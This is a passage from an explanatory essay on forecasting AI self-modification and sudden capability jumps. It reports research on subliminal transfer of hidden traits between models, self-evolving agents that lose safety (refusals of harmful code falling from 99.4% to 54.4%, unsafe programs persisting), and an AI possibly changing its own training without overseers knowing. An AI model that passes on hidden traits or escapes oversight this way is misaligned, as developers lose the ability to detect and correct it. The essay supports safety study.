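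*d* · *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = |*Jd*|<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models started with unrelated weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for an animal even when the two models differ. The study used small models whose designers had varied one thing at a time. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the comparison group, and their probability of naming it typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the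 two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened to 19% of students, with a typical rise of 0.8 percentage points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs, though it was usually weak.

Researchers also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required, and cites evidence that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that were equally common, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models and only 5–36% in another.

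An AI that writes training data for its own next version meets the original condition exactly, since teacher and student are the same model. If one version has picked up an unwanted trait, the next could inherit it from data that look harmless to every reader. The trait could be as serious as misalignment, which *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes other researchers have transmitted this way.

Testing the teacher model is more useful than reading the data it generates. Tang and colleagues found that, with number sequences, teachers with stronger preferences generally passed them on more strongly. But one snapshot of a model, taken partway through its original training, had a stronger effect on later snapshots than on a copy of itself. A developer who tested only a version's influence on a copy of itself might therefore underestimate its influence on later versions.

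The risk is different if the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token, a method developers increasingly use. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, sharing a starting point did not consistently increase transfer. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the teacher's probabilities in one version of the method, so some of the transfer came through the fairly obvious route of the probabilities for those names.

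### An agent that forecasts its own edits

Changes to a scaffold should be easier to predict, since a forecaster can read them. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecaster to the hyperagents system, in which an agent rewrites both its own code and the method it uses to improve itself. Before each new version is tested, a language model reads the proposed edit and the results of earlier edits, and estimates the probability of each possible outcome on each task. If the predicted score is lower than the current version's, the agent can revise the edit once.

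One edit to a prompt accidentally left English text in the middle of the program code. The forecaster gave an 88% probability that no task would finish. The agent then repaired the code, and the resulting version solved 11 tasks.

Most forecasts were much less certain. Xie and colleagues scored them by Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Each coding task had four possible outcomes, so a forecaster who gave each one 25% would have a loss of 0.75<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.75, and a perfect forecaster would have 0. In one block of tests that the researchers report in detail, the loss fell from 0.617 to 0.595 after an update to the forecaster.

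The agent periodically rewrote the forecaster's code and instructions based on the forecaster's past mistakes. On coding tasks, the proposed replacement predicted later edits better than the current forecaster in 19 of 28 comparisons. Across four kinds of task, the final forecaster's loss on a fixed set of early edits was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first one's. This second comparison is less convincing because the agent may have used the results of those edits to improve the forecaster.

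To measure how much reading the edit helped, the researchers hid it from the forecaster in 15 cases but left the earlier code and results visible. The forecaster's loss was about 16% lower when it could see the edit. Without the edit, it could still make forecasts by assuming that a new version would do roughly as well as its parent.

The agents also improved faster with the forecaster. On new coding tasks, the best agents with the forecaster typically gained 13.25 percentage points over the original, compared with 5.42 for ordinary hyperagents. But the agents with the forecaster used over three times as many tokens. When the researchers gave both systems the same number of tokens, the advantage was about 11% on a measure that rewards finding good agents early. Asking the agent to reconsider every edit, without a forecast, did nearly as well, and the difference could have been due to chance.

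Xie and colleagues then took a forecaster that had developed on paper reviewing and robot rewards and applied it to a new task, grading mathematics. Agents that used it typically scored 4 percentage points higher on unseen problems than agents that started with a fresh forecaster. The forecaster's experience was therefore useful in a new area, but this result measures the agents' performance, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

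### Failures that appear later or refuse to go away

The forecaster predicts scores on tasks chosen in advance. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that those scores would not show. They define misevolution as self-improvement by an agent that has unintended harmful results.

In one experiment, a coding agent attempted a set of software problems three times and wrote itself notes on useful strategies. Its weights didn't change. With the notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. People can read such notes, but it isn't obvious from advice about fixing software that an agent will refuse fewer harmful requests.

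The researchers also tested models that had generated their own training problems. All became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two that the researchers followed through 200 training steps. Agents that made and reused their own tools produced potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. In another test, an agent read records of past conversations in which reassurance had earned good feedback, then told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

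In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why a failure can persist after tests have exposed it. In their main example, a program checks for permission before every action. To save time, a language model rewrites it to remember the answer until the user's own permission record changes, and the new version passes every test. Later, the service starts letting people delegate permissions. Someone can now withdraw a permission without changing the user's record, so the program keeps acting without permission.

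The researchers introduced changes like this into systems that keep an archive of programs and choose among them by score. In 22 of 48 runs, the system was still choosing an unsafe program after 100 rounds, although each of those archives contained a correct one. The unsafe programs needed fewer resources to run and had earned high scores under the old rules. When the researchers rescored the archived programs under the new rules, the system chose a correct one in all 48 runs. Separate tests with new combinations of events still found unsafe behaviour in six of those runs.

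Failures also persisted when the rules hadn't changed. If the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests, a common rule left the current one running. Switching back to the original program, which was slower but correct, restored safety every time. Editing the original instead of the faulty version also helped. Of 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of ordinary editing, compared with one of the same 42 when the model edited the original.

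With either precaution (thorough testing from the start or a return to an earlier version that still passed), self-improvement still produced final programs that were all correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

### Past outcomes or a mechanism?

Past outcomes are enough to forecast a modification's effect if someone has made similar changes before and measured that effect. This is how the hyperagents' forecaster can predict most scores, and how a developer today could guess that training on insecure code is riskier for a large model than a small one. The gradual loss of safety during self-training would also be fairly easy to extrapolate if someone were measuring safety.

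Predicting the permission failure required understanding the mechanism. Every past result favoured the faster program, and the systems kept choosing it because of the old scores. But a programmer who read the code and knew about the new rule could have predicted exactly which actions would go wrong.

Subliminal learning was also predictable in principle. The calculation about shared weights needs no experiments, and it correctly implies that a model can influence a copy of itself through unrelated text. But it gives no reason to expect the weaker transfer between different models, which researchers found only through experiments.

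Emergent misalignment is the hardest case to predict. Nobody had a record of it in 2025, and the explanation that followed still doesn't show which models it will affect or why two nearly identical training runs end differently. The best forecasts so far combine past outcomes with evidence about the mechanism, and they are wrong about 30% of the time on a balanced test. They also cover only the failures someone thought to list. Before Betley and colleagues' accidental discovery, few people would have checked whether training a model on bad code had changed what it said about humans.

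## Does opacity make sudden capability gains harder to foresee?

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers partly because nobody was looking for it. New capabilities should be easier to foresee, since developers constantly look for them and plot them on graphs. But if nobody can explain how a system works, a gain in capability might still surprise its developers.

People call a gain sudden when a test score jumps, when the skill behind the score jumps, or when progress speeds up. These can happen separately. A student who goes from failing to passing may have improved by only one mark. A child who learns to ride a bicycle in an afternoon has made a real jump in skill. If a runner's best time was falling by one second a year and starts falling by three, she never improves overnight, but forecasts based on her old rate will soon be badly wrong.

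### Scores that jump when skill doesn't

Suppose an AI agent has to complete a task of 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If its chance of getting each step right is *p*, its chance of completing the task is *p*<sup>100</sup>.

| Success per step | Success on the 100-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 14 steps |
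| 0.98 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of mistakes, but a test of 50 attempts would probably record no successes at either level. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the score from near zero to more than a third. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the agent had suddenly learned to do the task.

A fully documented machine would show the same jump, so the jump has nothing to do with opacity. To predict it, a forecaster has to know that the test has 100 steps and measure how often the agent gets a single step right. Neither requires looking inside the agent.

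Real tasks are messier, because some steps are harder than others and a good agent corrects some of its mistakes. But the table shows how a score can stay near zero for a long time while the underlying skill improves steadily.

### A network that suddenly learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a more opaque jump. They trained a small one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their task used a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 was 37.

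There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training examples), then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this kind of delayed success grokking.

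Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It uses rotations:

1. It converts each number into an angle. In one part of the calculation, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle for their sum. To do this, it multiplies sines and cosines according to an identity that students learn in school: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
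3. For each possible answer, it turns back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what is left. The right answer leaves a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible.
4. It does the same with units worth 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, adds up the results and favours the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several sizes of turn because one size alone can't clearly separate the answers. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, gets a cosine of 1 at every size. The wrong answer 45 gets 0.998 at 14/113 of a turn per unit, but −0.99 at 35/113. If all five sizes counted equally, 37 would total 5 and 45 would total about 1.4.

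To check this account, the researchers removed the five sizes of turn from the network's output one at a time, and each removal made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five improved the loss by 70%.

They could then measure how much of this procedure existed at each point in training, and they did so in two ways. The restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five sizes of turn, so it falls as the procedure improves. The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs when it can't use those five sizes, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the procedure instead of memorised answers.

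For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the general procedure, but the memorised answers still interfered with its output on new pairs. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall during this period, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so an observer watching only the ordinary losses would have missed the change. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

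The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights. The general procedure works with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay gradually favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the jump never happened.

So the skill grew over thousands of epochs, even though the score jumped. This is the clearest case in which explaining a network revealed a gradual trend behind a surprising jump. However, the researchers found the trend only afterwards, because they needed the finished network to work out which five sizes of turn to measure. They say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers usually work out such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots.

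The measures also don't transfer easily. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had to adapt the analysis to study how networks learn related mathematical operations, because the original mathematics was specific to modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that some networks learn modular addition by a procedure called "Pizza" instead of the one called "Clock", and that researchers understand the finished procedures much better than the training that leads to them.

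Still, the explanation has led to some predictions. Vikrant Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between memorising and the general procedure, with the amount of training data affecting which one wins. They predicted that a network that had already switched to the general procedure would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that their experiments confirmed this.

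Nobody has built a comparable gauge for a skill like programming in a large model, because nobody can yet describe the whole procedure it would have to track. The closest example is the early warning from GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature, which researchers also found only after the fact.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about sudden gains in large language models began with test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and the score rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights to show the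 same rise, so the threshold depended on more than the task.

One of their examples shows how a mistaken explanation can mislead a forecaster. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google later built PaLM, a model with much the same design, which did clearly better than guessing at 540 billion weights.

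Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions is another example, and it is relevant to any system that tests changes to itself. It made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks but made a much larger model better. A developer who tried the method on a small model first would have rejected it. Wei and colleagues add that another team soon got the method to work on smaller models of a different design.

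They also recognized the scoring problem that the 100-step task illustrates. If a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, gradual improvement can look like a jump. On six of the tasks, they found the loss already improving in small models whose scores were still no better than chance. But they thought this explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

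Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo went further in 2023, arguing that emergent abilities might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed that sharp jumps in all-or-nothing scores could become smooth, predictable curves when they scored the same models with partial credit. They claimed that if a different measure makes an ability predictable, its unpredictability came from the measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they didn't tell people to stop using all-or-nothing scores.

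That is persuasive for arithmetic, but people often care about the all-or-nothing result. An attacker, for example, gains nothing from an attack that is 90% correct. A smooth curve for partial success helps predict the jump only if someone also knows how partial success turns into complete success.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) then tested whether gradual measures make the jumps disappear. It measured how often models chose the correct option on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, and the probability they gave to that option. The measures stayed flat until a model's loss on its general training text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The paper therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as an ability that is present in models with lower loss but not in those with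 higher loss.

If that is right, a developer can make useful forecasts about a second model after seeing where the first one crossed the threshold. The first crossing would still be a surprise, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where it will happen.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that better measures remove some of the jumps but not all of them. For example, models that differ only in their random seed can split into a group that has an ability and a group that doesn't. The average over many runs then rises gradually, even though hardly any single run does. A forecaster could reasonably estimate the probability that the next model will have the ability, but couldn't say whether it will.

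### When loss stopped tracking capability

Both sides of this dispute treated loss as the dependable quantity. It had fallen smoothly as models got bigger, so developers could forecast a new model's loss and then try to work out from it what the model could do. Evidence from late 2026 makes that second step look harder.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The multiple ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

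If loss determined capability, capability gains should have sped up at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports no such speed-up in two indexes that combine many tests, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. Either this ability or the loss can improve without much change in the other.

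Techkoll quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as writing that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do while hardly changing their loss. A forecaster who relied on loss would have missed that earlier gain and then predicted an acceleration in 2026 that the indexes don't show.

Loss remains useful for forecasting what one stage of training will produce. But when developers added another stage, the old relationship between loss and capability no longer held, and they could not have predicted this from the loss curve.

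### Forecasting how long a task AI can do

Many forecasters now extrapolate trends in capability itself. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to how long people take. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually takes much less than two hours to do them.

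In the original paper on this measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and public models had reached up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give a rough test of forecasting by trend. Doubling 50 minutes every seven months for 20 months gives about six hours, which is far too low. Doubling it every four months gives about 27 hours, which is almost exactly right. Both forecasts extend a straight line on the same kind of graph.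 They differ only in whether the forecaster trusted the long record or the latest few models, and forecasters couldn't tell from the graph which to trust.

A forecast based on an argument about causes could be less accurate than either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding it fairly plausible that developers would scale up reinforcement learning so much that horizons reached eight hours by August 2025. Developers did scale it up, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

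So trends can predict the progress of systems that nobody can explain, sometimes better than a plausible account of what drives that progress can. How reliable this trend is depends partly on the measurements behind it.

The choice of tasks noticeably affects the estimated rate of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had completion times measured from people, and the other times were estimated.

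ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

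The unit of measurement may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An ordinary improvement that took a model quickly through the 3-to-30-minute range would have looked like a sudden leap.

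Agents also don't fail in the way the 100-step calculation assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that took people roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its failures were random slips, it would have had both successes and failures on most tasks. GPT-5 seems to have lacked something that particular tasks needed, and a time horizon doesn't show what that was or when a later model would acquire it.

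### Running out of tests

Kinniment and colleagues also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier test set had so few very long tasks that METR called any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, testers can estimate only a minimum for its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this also makes an acceleration hard to detect.

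METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecast of programming skill is therefore little help in predicting when AI will become good at choosing research directions, which a self-improving AI would also need to do well.

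The gap is also wide for ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A trend may therefore accurately predict future test scores and still greatly exaggerate what people will be able to do with the system.

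### A hacking skill that arrived early

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

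The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anyone who planned their defences by the trend would have expected a model this good at it in about November, and so would have lost seven months of preparation. A gain that early is sudden by most standards, although the trend was already steep. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute likewise called the model a step up in an area that was improving rapidly anyway.

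Many people missed the jump at first because the best models were already close to the maximum score on several benchmarks, which made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look similar. Newer and harder benchmarks revealed the gap. A test that is too easy can hide a real leap, just as all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like one. Some testers had also used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

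Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws in the first place. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but much of the increase could have come from spending more on the search. Anthropic's programme for securing software had offered up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. In curl, heavily audited software that people had already searched with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

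*Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the model's release, argues that Mythos fit the existing trend once its larger size and the time that had passed are taken into account. It says the trend broke in model size, because developers had become able to make models bigger again. If so, people at Anthropic could have expected some of the jump in exploit development without explaining anything inside the network, because they knew how large the model was going to be. Outsiders didn't know this because the company kept it private, and making the network easier to explain would not have helped them foresee the jump.

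### When the process behind the trend changes

A trend combines the effects of everything developers are doing, so it can continue for years without anybody knowing why. For the same reason, people can't tell from the trend when developers are about to start doing something else.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that progress on Epoch AI's general index had roughly doubled in speed twice, but at different companies. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. Many people attribute the second speed-up to AI agents helping with research. Nobody had offered that explanation for the first, because agents were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as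 OpenAI, a year later.

Both explanations fit the curve so far, but they lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic caught up on a training method, its models should keep improving at the new, steady rate. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate could keep rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore had to use evidence from inside the company as well as test scores. To choose between the forecasts, forecasters need to know how people and AI do the research, which they could not learn from an account of the model's neurons.

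Self-modification could be another change of process that some forecasts would miss. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, greatly raised an agent's benchmark score without changing the model's weights, so the model's loss stayed the same. Anyone forecasting from the model's size or loss would have predicted no gain.

Testing may also be too slow. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's horizon, and in that time the Darwin Gödel Machine could produce dozens of new agents. The system scored its own agents as it went, so its developers could track their progress. But its quick tests covered one kind of programming task, and the scores would not have shown a gain in some other skill.

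Past progress gives good reason not to expect a sudden leap from self-modification. Since 2019, developers have changed models' size, training, tools and reasoning time, and the time horizon trend has become steeper without making one enormous leap. Self-modification might have the same effect, especially if it consists of many small edits that each need testing. However, people chose all those earlier changes and usually knew about them in advance. An AI that altered its own training could change the process without anyone knowing, and the first sign might be a score that no longer fitted the trend.

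A developer can guard against part of this without explaining the network, by recording every change to how the system trains and modifies itself and treating old trends as doubtful after a large change. The developer would then know when to expect a surprise. To predict which ability would jump, and by how much, they would need something closer to the explanation Nanda and colleagues had of how a network does addition, which they found only after the network had finished learning.

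## Does opacity make rapid self-improvement less likely?

A neuroscientist can't make herself cleverer by rewiring her own brain, because she doesn't know which connections to change and a mistake could kill her. If an AI's network is about as opaque to it as her brain is to her, the AI seems to face the same problem, so it shouldn't be able to redesign itself quickly.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this reasoning, although it counts against his seed AI claim. In 2008 a reader asked him whether people who edited the genes that build brains would be in the same kind of loop as a self-improving AI. He expected slow returns even without the 18 years each generation takes to grow up, because people have so little insight into how genes affect brains. He also said that an AI with no insight into the purpose of its own code would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably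 be responsible for most of its progress at that stage.

The reasoning fails if an AI understands itself much better than a neuroscientist understands her own brain, or if it can improve without understanding itself.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts arguing about rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected an AI to far surpass the rest of the world within weeks or hours once it could improve itself well. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that any single project could get so far ahead.

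Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that tries to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such a method itself, so it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. He compared the effect to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

A simple equation shows what this comparison depends on. Suppose *I* is the AI's capability, and it improves at this rate:

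rate of improvement = *c* × *I*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *c* sets the overall pace, and *a* sets how much added capability speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of capability takes 2<sup>1 − *a*</sup> times as long as the one before.

| Value of *a* | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter |

If *a* is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the equation predicts infinite capability within a finite time. In reality some limit would stop the growth first, but perhaps not soon.

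Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or improve explosively, because gradual progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This equation doesn't support that argument, because for any *a* between 0 and 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. He also thought that history had nearly ruled out strongly diminishing returns, but that separate argument needs its own evidence.

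If opacity makes every improvement equally harder to find, it lowers *c*, which delays an explosion without preventing one. If it also makes each new version harder to understand than the last, it lowers *a*, which could prevent the explosion.

Hanson doubted rapid self-improvement for reasons that had little to do with opacity. He imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

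The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built software to help it build better software. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. By then it had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

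Engelbart's programmers wrote their own software and could presumably explain most of it, but that wasn't enough to produce explosive improvement. Yudkowsky blamed the weak feedback loop between the tools and their users, since using a better mouse doesn't improve a person's brain.

Hanson kept to his view. Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) quotes his later description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture and the AI then improves very quickly.

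Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected AI to develop as it did. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down facts by hand. Yudkowsky expected insight into design to matter much more than computing power. Years later he wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity an AI needed to start generalising, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He took this as evidence that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been.

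He also conceded that capabilities could rise a long way before an AI began improving itself. This made it more plausible to him that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

His surprise about architecture also weakens the comparison with the neuroscientist. A language model's weights are enormously complicated, but the program that trains them is fairly short. An AI that can't understand its weights can still change that program, the training data or the amount of training.

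### Rewriting a mind and automating research

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for two processes. In the original sense, an AI inspects its own thinking and rewrites it. In the newer sense, AI systems help build the next model by doing the work of AI researchers, such as reading papers, curating data, writing training code and running experiments.

Suppose a model's working memory is too small for long research projects. If the model understood how its network stores information, it could enlarge the memory directly. Without that understanding, it might recognise the problem but not know how to fix it. It would then have to do research in the usual way, trying new training data or a different architecture and testing whether the next model remembered more.

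Opacity is a serious obstacle to the first process, but in the second, human researchers already work despite it and have made models far more capable without being able to explain them. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic thought recursive self-improvement had not yet been achieved but could arrive "before most institutions are prepared."

If fast improvement depended on an AI reading its own code, people who expected it for that reason should have become less confident when opaque networks turned out to work so well. Some critics complain that many didn't. Yudkowsky called recursion the biggest reason to expect a sudden leap, but never the only one, so he could still expect one without contradicting himself. But anyone who stays just as confident after losing their main reason should explain what has replaced it.

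The second process can also fail if one generation of AI designs flawed training tasks, because the next may learn to exploit the flaws rather than become more capable.

### Does a model know itself better than outsiders do?

A model can be wrong about how it works. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers had traced a different procedure. The model had probably learned the explanation from text and the procedure from training on sums.

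In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Jack Lindsey looked for better self-knowledge in a model. He recorded the model's internal activity while it processed a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the word's concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it detected one.

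When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It couldn't have inferred this from its own reply, because it hadn't yet written anything about the concept. With the best settings, it detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 runs where he injected nothing.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that. It usually described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state.

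Smaller models can have this ability too, but it is fragile. Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the injection test on Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got the same 20%. Performance collapsed when they asked for the answer in other ways, such as multiple choice. But the model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to predict simple properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts. They also trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, to make the same predictions, using records of the Llama model's behaviour. The Llama model was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. The advantage didn't extend to more complicated tasks.

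These results suggest that models have some privileged information about themselves, but not the kind an engineer would need to improve them. Detecting the concept of bread doesn't show that a model can identify which weights to change to become better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues had models forecast the side effects of their own fine-tuning, which is much closer to what a self-modifying AI would have to do, and the models did slightly worse than guessing.

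An AI can also study itself from outside, with the tools that human researchers use. The AI agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues did this kind of work on another model. In 2025, Anthropic built agents to investigate a model it had trained to have a hidden goal. An agent working alone found the goal 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

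Work like this suits AI because much of it is examining millions of small parts in the same way. If the tools improve enough, an AI might adjust millions of its own circuits one at a time without understanding the whole very well. Some people therefore worry that interpretability research, which is usually meant to make AI safer, could make rapid self-improvement possible. But so far developers have gained far more from larger training runs and better training methods than from editing circuits, and nobody has shown that this is about to change.

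### A machine that waits for a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the opposite of an AI that tinkers with itself. His Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, changes itself only after proving that the change will help. It works like this:

1. The machine begins with a program for its task and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and how to measure success.
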